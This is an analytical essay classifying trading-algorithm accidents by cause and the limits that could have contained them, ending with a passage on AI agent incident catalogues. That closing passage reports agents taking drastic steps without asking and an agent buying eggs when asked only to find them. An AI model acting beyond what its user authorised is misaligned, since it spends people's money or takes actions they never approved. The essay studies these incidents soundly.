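A limit that people loosen on purpose still works as set, so it is not a lost constraint, even if they later forget about it. In March 2020, during the turmoil at the start of the COVID pandemic, Citigroup raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price move to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. On 2 May 2022, the limit was too loose and suspended only eight of the trader's orders. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

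### Five questions in order

An investigator can classify an incident by asking these questions in turn and stopping at the first "yes":

1. Did the live code, settings or standing data differ from what the responsible people had approved, and would the approved version have prevented the harm? If so, it was a deployment error.
2. Did the system receive a wrong value for this task, and would the intended value have prevented the harm? If so, it was an input error.
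3. Leaving its limits aside, did the program depart from its specification, and would a faithful program have avoided the harm? If so, it was a coding defect.
4. Did a limit in the specification fail to work, and would it have prevented the harm? If so, it was a lost constraint.
5. Was there a limit missing from the specification that the principals would have endorsed beforehand and that would have prevented the harm? If so, it was an omitted constraint.

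If every answer is "no", the incident belongs to none of the five kinds. The principals may have accepted the risk or pursued the wrong objective, or the market may have collapsed for other reasons.

The order of the questions matters because many incidents would get more than one "yes". Everbright's program called the wrong function and also failed to enforce the trader's limit. The limit would not have mattered that morning if the program had bought only 24 stocks, so the questions about what the system did come before those about what could have stopped it. An investigator should still answer the later questions, because the answers identify the enabling conditions. Counting only the first "yes" would understate how often a missing or broken limit contributed to the harm.

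Infinium's oil trades of February 2010 are hard to classify because several things went wrong at once. The strategy was meant to trade an energy fund against crude oil futures, but its configuration reversed the two. The firm bought 4,612 oil contracts within 24 seconds. Finextra's *HFT firm's faulty algo blamed for oil price surge*, citing Reuters, put the loss at about $1 million and attributed the price surge to a coding error, which would make this a coding defect.

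CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) against Neil Brookes, who had developed the strategy, attributes the flood of orders to an error in the strategy's configuration file. The configuration was reversed, and a correct one would have prevented the orders, so on this account the incident was a deployment error. The notice against Infinium itself mentions the configuration only to explain why a shutdown limit failed. The limit was based on quantities suitable for the energy fund, so it did not stop purchases of oil. By that account, the cause of the original malfunction is unknown and could have been a bug.

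Even then, the answer to the first question is probably "yes", because the strategy had not completed the firm's testing procedure and neither notice mentions a waiver. Without approval, it should not have been trading in the live market. "Deployment error" is therefore the best classification, unless there is evidence that a manager had approved both the early launch and the configuration file.

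Infinium's limit on order size didn't stop the error from growing, because every order was for a single contract. Brookes was relying on another safety system, which was supposed to stop trading if the firm's orders filled at ten or more a second. It had worked many times before, but it failed that afternoon, when Infinium was buying nearly 200 contracts a second on average.

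## Missing limits outside the algorithm

The failures at Knight, Citigroup, Everbright and Infinium began in different ways, but in each case no limit between the program and the exchange stopped the orders in time. Knight had no automatic capital limit for the whole firm, and Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. An outside limit can block a bad order whether it came from bad instructions, bad code or a typing error. It is less clear whether a missing outside limit is a separate kind of failure or another omitted constraint.

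### What each limit can catch

A price collar rejects an order priced too far from a reference price. Suppose the collar is 5% wide and a program splits a sale into many child orders, each trading 0.1% below the one before. If the reference is the last trade, the collar never rejects anything, and after 70 orders the price has fallen almost 7%. If the reference is the price when the sale began, the collar rejects the 52nd order. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, recommends in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that firms handling large market orders compare later child orders with the market price when the first one went out, so that they can track the orders' combined effect.

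Order-size limits cap the number of shares in an order or the order's value. They stop a single huge order but not many small ones. Knight's unwanted trades averaged about 100 shares each and Infinium's oil orders were for one contract each, so a cap low enough to stop them would have stopped ordinary orders too. A cap on each stock is also a weak defence against an oversized basket. After its accident, Citigroup cut its limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, according to the PRA. The trader's error had multiplied every order in the basket by about 7,700, so even the new limit would have blocked only orders intended to be above roughly $33,000.

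ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, tells firms in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of child orders, because small orders can add up. A check on the running total stops an algorithm that is stuck in a loop, as Knight's Power Peg was.

Position and capital limits apply to what the firm has accumulated. To work before the trade, they must also count orders that have been sent but not yet filled. For example, a desk with a $10 million limit might hold $8 million of shares and have another $5 million of purchase orders waiting at the exchange. A check on holdings alone would accept a further $1 million order, and the desk could end up with $14 million. The SEC noted that the position limits for Knight's trading groups had this gap.

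A limit can also miss runaway trading if it subtracts short positions from long ones. Knight bought $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others, for a gross position of $6.65 billion but a net position of $350 million. If both sides grew steadily, a $500 million limit on the net position would not have stopped the router.

Message limits cap how often a firm may submit, change or cancel orders. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second on 1 August 2012, or only about ten a second in each stock. A limit for each stock could easily have missed a burst that a limit for the whole router would have caught. FINRA criticises firms that leave this kind of gap by failing to add up one customer's messages across connections and trading venues.

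A kill switch helps only after somebody notices a problem. A kill switch would have been too late at Everbright, whose program generated all its unintended orders within two seconds, but not at Knight, where the trading went on for 45 minutes.

The table shows what each limit would probably have done in the three main incidents. The price collar in the first row is 3% wide, measured from the starting price. The entries are inferences, except those for Citigroup's order-size limits, message limit and cancellation, which had the effects shown.

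| Limit | Flash Crash sale, 2010 | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Pauses the sale before the low | Stops trading in about half the stocks or more, after they have moved | Pauses sales of each stock that falls 3% |
| Order-size limit | Nothing, as the fund meant to sell this much | Nothing, as the orders were small | Cut the basket by more than half |
| Running total of child orders | Nothing | Stops each order when it is full | Nothing, as the parent order was wrong |
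| Gross capital limit for the firm | Probably nothing | Stops the router within minutes | Stops the basket before it trades |
| Message limit | Probably nothing | Stops the router if it covers all stocks together | Suspended many of the orders |
| Kill switch | Stops the sale if somebody judges it wrong | Stops the router once staff use it | The trader cancelled after 14 minutes |

The Flash Crash column has the fewest useful entries. Most outside limits apply to orders that are unusual for the firm or more than it can afford, but the fund intended to sell the amount it did and could afford to. Only a limit on price or pace would have changed the sale, and the fund could have included either in its own instruction.

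### What the rules require

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The rule, codified at *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the broker itself. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Brokers must keep these financial limits under their "direct and exclusive control", review all their controls at least once a year, and have their chief executives certify them.

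The rule sets no numerical limits. SEC staff published answers to common questions in 2014 but left each broker to set its credit and capital thresholds using "reasonable business judgment", according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The rule also covers only securities, so it would not have applied to the sale of E-mini futures on 6 May 2010.

European rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, covers testing and release in separate articles from live limits. Before release, a firm must test an algorithm away from its live systems, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must also cap the number of instruments and venues the algorithm may use, its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders.

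Once the algorithm is live, RTS 6 requires price collars, caps on order value and volume, and message limits. The collars must apply both to each order and over a period of time, which addresses the problem of a reference price that drifts down with the market. The firm must also count a strategy's runs and disable it after a set number, until a designated person turns it back on. The trader and an independent risk team must watch the trading, with alerts arriving within five seconds. An alert after five seconds would have been soon enough for Knight but would have come after Everbright's orders had gone out.

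Separate duties make it easier to tell which part of a firm's work failed. RTS 6 requires a record of every material software change, including who made it, who approved it and when. An investigator can use those records to identify the approved version, d*, and compare it with the version that was running. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention software releases, so the SEC relied on the rule's general requirement for risk controls when it found that Knight lacked procedures for installing new code, keeping old code inactive and responding to incidents. A bad rollout, a missing limit or both can therefore breach the American rule.

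Exchanges in the EU must run their own checks under a companion regulation. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the British FCA's handbook, lists price collars and caps on order value and volume. These checks cannot replace a firm's own limits, because an exchange does not know what the firm meant to trade or what it is sending to other exchanges. Everbright's orders passed the Shanghai exchange's checks for that reason.

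### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews suggest that most firms now have pre-trade limits but do not always set or manage them well. In its 2025 review of ten firms, the FCA judged these controls adequate at all ten. It found that many firms ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. But at some firms nobody had clear, documented responsibility for the limits, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the seller's simulation tests. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's answer to a freedom of information request, states that the regulator used attestations, which are formal statements from a firm, to secure improvements at two of the ten.

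FINRA's findings are less reassuring than the FCA's. Some brokers set thresholds that made no sense for their business or could not show that their thresholds were reasonable. Others left some types of order out of their price checks, such as limit orders for the closing auction, or had no adequate procedure for restoring limits after temporarily raising them. Knight's price control and Citigroup's suspension threshold had similar weaknesses. FINRA doesn't say how many brokers had each fault, and the FCA's ten firms all traded their own money, so both sets of findings may be right.

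In response to the May 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, European regulators jointly reviewed pre-trade limits in 2024. They found that most firms used such limits but that the firms' methods were "not always robust". ESMA's briefing, which came out of that review and is not binding, advises that traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order, and that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order. At Citigroup, re-entering the order would at least have given the trader another chance to notice the number in the wrong box.

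The briefing also recommends that firms account for AI when they set limits, because some firms now trade on signals from neural networks and generative models, often without human involvement. Order limits suit this use well because they work even when no one can explain the signal.

### Merrill Lynch's high thresholds

Merrill Lynch had hard blocks on its orders but still disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) attributed the disruptions to thresholds that were far too high. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading. For some strategies the limit was 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

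SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes four blocks on orders, covering quantity, value, limit price and duplicates. It also describes two of the accidents. In September 2012 a customer wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day, but a trader sent the whole order for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013 Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99% within two seconds.

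In a third accident, in May 2013, a Merrill trader entered a market order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum, about 12% of an average day's volume, with less than a minute of trading left. According to ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), the trader then worried that part of the order was stuck in the firm's system and told an algorithm to sell another 150,000 shares aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent, and the exchanges cancelled every trade at or below $87.56. Merrill's limit for blocking most institutional orders was $250 million, far above the first order's value of about $36 million.

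The same loose controls let through two kinds of mistake. The Tyco and Qualys orders look like input errors, because the program received the wrong instruction for a single task. The Anadarko sale is closer to an omitted constraint. The trader wanted to sell quickly, and nothing in the exchanges' account suggests that the programs departed from their instructions, but the trader is unlikely to have agreed in advance to sell at one cent.

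The mistake was in the timing, so the cap needed to apply to the quantity sent to the exchange at once. A lower cap on order size would not have fully solved the problem, because the Tyco customer did want to trade 200,000 shares, and a firm that rejected every order above 50,000 would have turned away legitimate business.

Merrill reviewed its controls periodically and found that they worked as expected, but the reviews did not consider whether the thresholds were low enough to be effective. Between July 2011 and October 2014, the firm asked exchanges to cancel clearly erroneous trades more than 200 times, which was ample evidence that the thresholds were too high. ESMA now expects firms to record how often each limit triggers. A limit that never triggers may be too loose, or there may have been no errors to catch. Comparing the count with the number of requests to cancel trades would have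 shown that Merrill's limits were too loose.

The firm paid $12.5 million to the SEC and $3 million to the exchanges, without admitting or denying the findings.

### Whether a missing limit is an omitted constraint

Merrill had approved its thresholds, and they worked as set, so they were neither deployment errors nor lost constraints. The firm would presumably have accepted lower thresholds, since it later cut one limit by a factor of 500. Whether those lower thresholds count as omitted constraints depends on whether the specification covers only the task and the limits on how to do it, or also every check on the orders after they leave the algorithm.

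The argument for including every check is that engineers can choose where to put a limit. A floor of $49.50 has much the same effect whether the trader types it into the order, a programmer writes it into the algorithm or the risk department enforces it before orders leave the firm. It would be odd to classify a missing floor differently depending on where it should have been. Algorithms and their risk limits are also not always kept separate in practice. ESMA advises firms to write hard blocks into the algorithm's own code where possible, and the FCA found that some firms list an algorithm's risk limits in the same inventory as its intended behaviour.

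If missing limits outside the algorithm count as omitted constraints, then omitted constraints account for most of the record. Knight omitted a capital limit, Citigroup a limit on baskets, and Merrill a sensible cap on order size. Nearly every incident that grows large involves a missing or weak limit, so readers would learn almost nothing from the label about how an incident began. A study that counted incidents this way would find that omissions dominate, but mainly because of how it defined them.

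The argument for a narrower specification is that some limits matter only after something else has gone wrong. The test is whether a correct run of the task could ever breach the limit. An algorithm that sells without a price floor can sell down to $40 without malfunctioning, so the floor belongs in the task specification. Knight's router would never have come near a firm-wide capital limit while correctly filling 212 small customer orders. The missing capital limit was therefore a failure of defence, and the harm began when the deployment missed a server.

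The narrower reading fits the definition of an omission, which requires harm from a system that ran as instructed, though some overlap remains. In the Anadarko sale, the algorithm caused the damage by correctly following the trader's instruction, and Merrill's controls outside the algorithm also failed to stop it. The missing price limit in the order was an omitted constraint, and the weak controls on outgoing orders were an enabling condition. The narrower reading is better for diagnosis because it lets a report record the two separately.

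Whether outside limits count as part of the specification or as a separate defence also affects who has to make the repair. If every limit belongs to the specification, whoever wrote the instruction or designed the program would naturally add a missing one. At Knight, the designers might have added a limit to the router's own code. But Power Peg once had such a limit, and it stopped working when Knight moved the share counter. If outside limits are a separate defence, Knight's technicians have to fix how they install code, and its risk staff have to build a check that works even when the router's code is wrong.

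Regulators largely treat a broker's limits as a separate duty from the design of its customer's algorithm. Under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, a broker must keep control of its own financial limits even when the customer designs the algorithm. The EU's RTS 6 requires a broker that gives customers direct access to the market to apply limits "separate and distinct" from theirs. If a fund forgets a price floor and its broker lets the order through, each has failed at a different duty.

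Separate limits are valuable only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one order in 1,000 lacks a limit it needs, and that the check at the exit misses one bad order in 50. If the two failures are independent, one order in 50,000 is bad and gets through. If both depend on the same faulty data, the exit check could miss every bad order, which would raise the rate to one in 1,000. At Citigroup, one missing price feed weakened both the total on the trader's screen and the warning about the basket's size. FINRA advises firms to have a substitute, such as the previous day's closing price, ready for when reference data is missing.

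### Leveson's case against single causes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, would object to searching for a single fault that started an incident. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when a system's controls, which include managers, procedures and regulators as well as software, do not keep its behaviour within safe bounds. This can happen even when every part works as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software probably mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines too early, although the legs and the software both met their specifications.

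Leveson describes four ways control can be inadequate, and all four occur in the trading cases. People may fail to provide a control that safety requires, as Citigroup's London desk did with its baskets. They may take a harmful action, as Knight's staff did when they removed the correct code from seven servers. A control may come too late, as Knight's position monitor did when heavy trading slowed it. Or someone may end a control too soon, like the Goldman Sachs employee who lifted the blocks on outgoing orders.

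She warns that naming a single cause tends to end the inquiry early. A firm that blames the missed server may discipline a technician and change nothing else. Knight's response to its test-data loss in 2011 was similarly narrow. Faults can also lie between parts that each look sound on their own. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its algorithms one system at a time, without following an order through the whole chain.

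"Inadequate control" describes Knight, Citigroup and Merrill equally well, but they needed different repairs. Knight had to compare the files on its servers, Merrill had to lower its thresholds, and Citigroup had to fix a screen and add a limit on baskets. Leveson's method can produce these details, since it requires investigators to examine each control and ask why it was inadequate. She objects to stopping at one fault, but an investigator can identify the first fault without stopping there. A firm with limited staff also has to decide what to repair first, so it helps to know which single correction would have prevented the loss. Knight's seven updated servers provide direct evidence about the rollout, but no comparison as good exists for the firm's management or culture.

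Knight's staff made matters worse that morning by acting on a wrong diagnosis, so finding the actual fault mattered. But they could have ended the losses without any diagnosis by disconnecting the router. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide them in an incident. They would still have had to find the eighth server before reconnecting the router.

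## Which kind of failure is more common in trading

Of fifteen well-documented trading accidents, deployment errors triggered five, input errors another five, and omitted constraints only two. However, ten of the fifteen grew large because a limit was missing or too loose. How common omissions appear therefore depends on whether one counts only triggers or also missing safeguards. These accidents became public because of their size or a regulator's interest, so the sample cannot show how often either kind of failure occurs.

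### Fifteen accidents coded twice

The table's middle column gives each accident's trigger, according to the five diagnostic questions. The last column gives the limit that would most probably have kept the loss small. Many entries in that column are inferences, because firms seldom publish all their limits. The table leaves out AXA Rosenberg, whose model lost money without any burst of orders, and Citigroup's 2018 auction accident, where the mistake was that staff failed to send an order.

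| Accident | Trigger | What let it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Fubon, June 2005 | Input error | Missing limit on order size |
| Mizuho, December 2005 | Input error | Missing limit on quantity |
| Infinium (Nasdaq futures), October 2009 | Deployment error | Missing limit on total sales |
| Blue Fire, January 2010 | Coding defect, probably | Missing limit on trades with itself |
| Infinium (oil futures), February 2010 | Deployment error, probably | Lost constraint: automatic shutdown |
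| Flash Crash sale, May 2010 | Omitted constraint, perhaps | Missing limit on pace |
| Knight (test data), October 2011 | Deployment error | Missing rule to stop quoting after a trade |
| Knight (router), August 2012 | Deployment error | Lost constraint: share counter |
| Merrill (Tyco), September 2012 | Input error | Loose limit on order size |
| Merrill (Qualys), April 2013 | Input error | Loose limit on order size |
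| Merrill (Anadarko), May 2013 | Omitted constraint | Loose limit on order size |
| Everbright, August 2013 | Coding defect | Lost constraint: check on available funds |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2013 | Deployment error, probably | Working limit that an employee lifted |
| Citigroup (router), May 2021 | Not known | Lost constraint: duplicate check |
| Citigroup (basket), May 2022 | Input error | Missing limit on basket value |

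In the last column, seven accidents grew because of a missing limit, three because of a loose one, four because of a lost constraint and one because an employee lifted a working block. Every row has a faulty limit of some kind, but that partly results from the method, since for almost any accident one can find a limit that could have contained it.

The totals also depend on smaller choices. Knight's router accident counts as a lost constraint because of the disabled share counter, but it could also count as a missing capital limit. Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times, and if each disruption had its own row, loose limits would be by far the most common enabling condition. The Mizuho and Tyco accidents each came from a single order, so they were not strictly runaway incidents. Without them, deployment errors would outnumber input errors five to three.

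### How common errant algorithms are

Interviews can uncover accidents that never led to a penalty. In 2012, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago held more than thirty interviews with technology vendors, brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearing houses, almost all of them American, according to the bank's *How Do Clearing Organizations Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012).

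Carol Clark summarised the results in the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). Two-thirds of the firms that traded their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, as had two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange. Such accidents were more common than the researchers had expected, with "no clear patterns as to their cause".

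These figures show that errant algorithms were not rare, but they do not give a yearly rate, because a firm with one accident in ten years counts the same as a firm with one a month. Every exchange had encountered the problem, which is unsurprising because an exchange receives orders from many firms. The lack of a pattern may mean that the causes were mixed, but with so few firms, a substantial difference between causes could easily have gone unnoticed.

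Some of the interviews point to weak deployment. A few firms said they deployed new strategies within minutes by altering old code. One firm had two runaway algorithms, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the first. But most firms that built their own systems also said they applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies to save time, so the same firms were often weak on both deployment and limits.

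No one seems to have surveyed trading firms on the same question since. In its 2025 review of ten firms, the FCA assessed their controls but did not count their accidents. The European Union has a much larger dataset because financial companies there must now report major technology incidents. They reported 3,383 in 2025, mostly system failures and external disruptions, according to FOW (2026). That total covers banks, payment firms and insurers as well as investment firms, and the "system failure" category is too broad to separate a bad release from an old bug.

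### What exchange notices add

Exchanges publish short disciplinary notices about accidents far smaller than Knight's, and many of them identify a technical cause. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* analyses 846 notices that CME issued from 2018 to 2024, but sorts them by the rule broken rather than by technical cause. Failure to supervise appears in 153 of them. CME Group counts automated trading systems among the "agents" that a firm must supervise, so this category includes both software malfunctions and staff misconduct.

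Spoofing is the largest category, with 204 notices, and it hides some omitted constraints. Cornerstone Research includes in it a CME rule against reckless disregard for orderly trading, which the exchange also uses against badly limited algorithms. Four such cases involved no allegation of spoofing:

- CME Group fined theAlgoLab.com, which licensed trading software to customers, for a system that closed positions with market orders regardless of how much the order book could absorb. On two occasions its orders set off other traders' stop orders, and the exchange briefly halted all Swiss franc futures and options.
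- Chunyu Mao scheduled orders for later dates and did not consider market conditions before his system sent them. They repeatedly moved prices sharply between 2020 and 2022.
- Bradley Tenharmsel's system had price bands, but CME Group found that Tenharmsel had set them at a level that defeated their purpose. In October 2021 the system sold thousands of Treasury futures as the market reopened after a halt.
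- Timo Mohnani removed a rule that capped order sizes according to each market's past volume. CME Group found that his system then pushed a currency future down 142 ticks, or minimum price steps, in three seconds.

Mohnani's case is the most doubtful of the four. He had used the missing limit until shortly before the accident, which suggests he saw a need for it, but he chose to remove it. If he understood the danger and went ahead, the case is an accepted risk.

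Three other cases look like deployment errors. CME Group found that Aardvark Trading misconfigured its code and ignored its own deployment policy, and that its system then traded about 17,000 interest-rate contracts. The National Law Review summarises a case in which a firm misconfigured a new function for requesting quotes and failed to keep its traders from using it before it was tested. The most recent notice, ICE Futures U.S.'s *Settlement of Charges Against DV Trading LLC* (2026), concerns a system that traded oil futures on a stale data feed in October 2024.

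Coding defects account for three more. At Virtu, a change to the code exposed a logic error in how the system offset a position, according to CME Group. Volant's new logic for hedging trades malfunctioned. Faxon's system did not recognise its own orders in the market data and reacted to them with new ones, minutes before a futures contract expired. CME Group found that Faxon had not properly tested how the system behaved at expiry.

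Two cases are hard to classify. In June 2013 a Citadel server spent about a minute resending orders that had already been filled. CME Group attributed this to a software malfunction, which a bug or a bad installation could have caused. WH Trading's system responded to prices that the exchange had derived from the system's own quotes, so it kept widening the gap between its bids and offers. FX News Group's *WH Trading to pay $30k fine for alleged CME rule violations* reports 191 bursts of more than 200 different prices in under a second. This was a coding defect if the firm had specified that the system should ignore its own quotes, or an omitted constraint if nobody had thought of it.

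The next table adds these twelve cases to the fifteen accidents.

| Trigger | Fifteen accidents | Twelve notices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment error | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Omitted constraint | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Input error | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Coding defect | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Unclear | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Deployment errors are still more common, but the difference is too small to matter. If Goldman had approved its faulty setting and WH Trading had never thought of the missing rule, there would be seven deployment errors and seven omitted constraints.

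Three of the four omissions in the notices involve individual traders, while all three deployment errors involve firms. A trader who both writes the instruction and runs the program has no separate approved version for the live one to differ from. Large firms have more servers, releases and approvals, so they have more ways to make a deployment error and better records to prove that one occurred.

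In at least five of the 27 cases, staff prolonged or worsened the trouble by restarting a system, lifting a block or going back to old code. Knight and Goldman are two of these cases. In a third, Virtu mistakenly unlocked a system that its automatic controls had shut down. CME Group found that Volant switched its system off, misdiagnosed the fault and started the system again, which caused a second disturbance. DV Trading moved its system to a test environment and redeployed it several times without fixing the fault. A tally of triggers does not include these responses.

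### Why factories and data centres give different answers

Two organisations outside finance have published percentages that seem to conflict. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied 34 incidents in which industrial control systems, such as those that run machinery and chemical plants, failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of the company's postmortems (written reviews of failures) from 2010 to 2017.

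| Study | What it sorts by | Largest category | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, 34 incidents | Stage at which the primary cause arose | Specification, 44% | Changes after commissioning, 20% |
| Google, thousands of outages | Event that set off the outage | New program version, 37% | New configuration, 31% |
| Google, the same outages | Underlying cause | Software, 41% | Development process failure, 20% |

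HSE's 44% is 15 of 34 incidents. Even if those incidents had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie between about 29% and 61%. The sample was not random, because HSE wanted cases that straightforward precautions could have prevented, and a clearer specification is one such precaution. The analysis is also old. *Out of control* (2003) kept it unchanged from the 1995 edition, although HSE maintains that the lessons still apply.

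Google's sample is far larger, but its figures do not show that 68% of outages came from deployment errors. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines a "push" as any change to a service's running software or its configuration, so an outage caused by a coding defect in a correctly installed program still counts under "binary push", Google's term for a new program version. Poor deployment planning accounts for only about 7% in Google's list of underlying causes.

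The two organisations also count different events as failures. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, the company's teams commonly write a postmortem after downtime that users can see. A service that stays up and works as designed may never get one, even if what it does is unwise. An industrial controller that meets its specification can still injure someone, and a safety regulator would naturally study such a case.

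HSE and Google also classify incidents by different stages of a system's life. If a designer leaves out a requirement and engineers later release the resulting program, HSE would assign the incident to specification and Google would assign the trigger to the release, and both would be right. Google's five largest underlying causes don't include a separate category for specification, so it may have spread such faults across software, development process and "complex system behaviors".

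Under HSE's scheme, Knight's router accident would probably count as a change after commissioning, and the Flash Crash sale as a fault of specification. Under Google's list of triggers, Knight's accident would count as a failed software release, but no known release set off the Flash Crash. The closest category would be a change in user behaviour, because the fund chose a faster way to sell than it had used before. That category accounts for 9% of Google's outages and does not cover whether the user should have set a limit.

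### Which accidents leave a record

Databases of enforcement cases reflect regulators' focus on controls. NYU Law's database entry for Knight lists the rules the firm allegedly broke but omits the missed server and the share counter. A researcher who used such entries to count causes would classify a deployment error as a missing control.

A lawful order can still have inadequate limits. CME defended the Flash Crash order as legitimate, and if the market had absorbed it, nobody outside the fund would have had reason to ask about its missing limits. Omissions are even harder to trace when many firms make them at once. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) describes how programs that sold volatility, in effect betting on calm markets, closed their positions together in February 2018. The VIX, an index of expected swings in American share prices, rose from 17 to 50 in two days. Each program may have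 done exactly what its owner wanted, in which case there would be no faulty software release to find and perhaps no broken rule.

Most small accidents stay private. Aardvark's systems had gone wrong several times in June and October 2014 without much effect on the market, and CME Group mentioned those episodes only when it penalised the firm for the larger one in November. One exchange told the Chicago Fed's researchers that it could detect an errant algorithm that moved prices but not one that slowly built up a position.

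Firms also have reason to admit deployment errors more readily than bad instructions. Knight quickly attributed its loss to a software installation, a specific fault with an obvious repair. Waddell & Reed, the reported seller in the Flash Crash, defended its order. To admit that an instruction was bad, a firm must concede that a manager or trader made a poor decision, and there may be no error message or mismatched file that would compel it to do so.

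Most of these effects hide omitted constraints more than deployment errors, but careful deployment also keeps some deployment errors out of the record. A faulty release that loses a few hundred dollars in a careful firm's pilot trades never enters public datasets, while the same fault at a careless firm may become famous. There could therefore be far more deployment errors than the record suggests, even if their share of serious accidents is no higher.

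### Losses to firms and disruption of markets

Knight's deployment error cost it about $461 million, the largest published loss among the fifteen accidents. Input errors cost Mizuho more than $300 million and Citigroup $48 million, and a deployment error cost Goldman $38 million. Deployment errors have the larger published total only because of Knight. Without that accident, the published losses from input errors would be more than seven times those from deployment errors. The losses also depend on how many trades the exchanges cancelled, and cancellations greatly reduced Goldman's.

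An omitted constraint rarely produces a loss as clear as Knight's, which was the cost of getting rid of positions it did not want. The fund in the Flash Crash wanted to sell, so its loss was the difference between the prices it got and the prices it would have got by selling more carefully. Nobody can observe that difference, but on an order of $4.1 billion, each 1% off the average price would have cost about $41 million.

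Of these cases, the Flash Crash disrupted the market most. It erased almost $1 trillion in share value within half an hour, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), though most of that value soon returned. The figure is not comparable with Knight's loss, because investors who did not trade during those minutes lost little or nothing. The missing limit was also only one cause of the crash.

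Knight's accident was less disruptive than its cost suggests. The SEC found that in 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. Some other traders got worse prices as a result, and others got better ones. Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight, but a broad index of European shares fell about 4% after its sales.

Exchange faults can be costly to others even without runaway trading. In January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange accidentally ran its main and backup systems at the same time, which disrupted the opening auctions for more than 2,800 securities. FinTech Global's *NYSE hit with $9m SEC fine after trading system failure* reports that the main system treated auctions as finished when they had not taken place. According to the Chicago Fed, a technical error at Nasdaq during Facebook's stock market debut in May 2012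 reportedly cost the bank UBS more than $350 million and cost Knight $35.4 million, less than three months before Knight's own disaster.

A malfunction can disrupt a market even without a trade. In May 2013, a system at 303 Proprietary Trading sent more than 27,000 messages to CME in under two seconds. No orders reached the market, but CME Group found that the messages brought down one of the exchange's gateways and affected up to 437 customer sessions.

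## What catalogues of AI agent incidents show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a cryptocurrency wallet. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 72 incidents in which agents caused harm in ordinary use, 62 of which involved no attacker. Most often the agent acted on the wrong thing or took a drastic step without asking. It is much harder to tell whether omitted constraints or deployment errors caused these incidents, because the catalogue's labels mainly describe what the agent did, and seldom what people had told it or which settings were live.

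### Requests that leave limits unstated

An execution algorithm has a fixed set of inputs, so a fund manager who leaves the price floor blank can see the omission, and the program can only trade the named shares. An agent might be asked to "sell these shares today without upsetting the market". It has to decide how large a price move would upset the market, without being told whether it may borrow money or open a new account to finish the job. People use agents to avoid spelling out such details, so a typical request leaves many constraints unstated.

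*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists unclear user intentions among the possible causes of incidents. People can disagree about whether a summary is "concise", but anyone can check whether it has three sentences. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between payment rules. A program can enforce a ban on payments to a particular account number, whereas a ban on paying "people I don't like" needs interpretation.

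A case in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) complicates the test for an omitted constraint, which is whether a faithful run of the instruction would still have done the harm. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The request didn't rule out a purchase, but if every unstated limit counted as an omission, almost any mistake by an agent would count as one, because the user could always have forbidden it.

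It makes more sense to include in the specification whatever a reasonable person would understand from the request. Most people would take "find" to exclude buying, so Operator departed from its specification. A user would omit a constraint if they asked an agent to delete all files older than five years, forgetting that some were the only copies.

### How ROGUE-AI counted incidents

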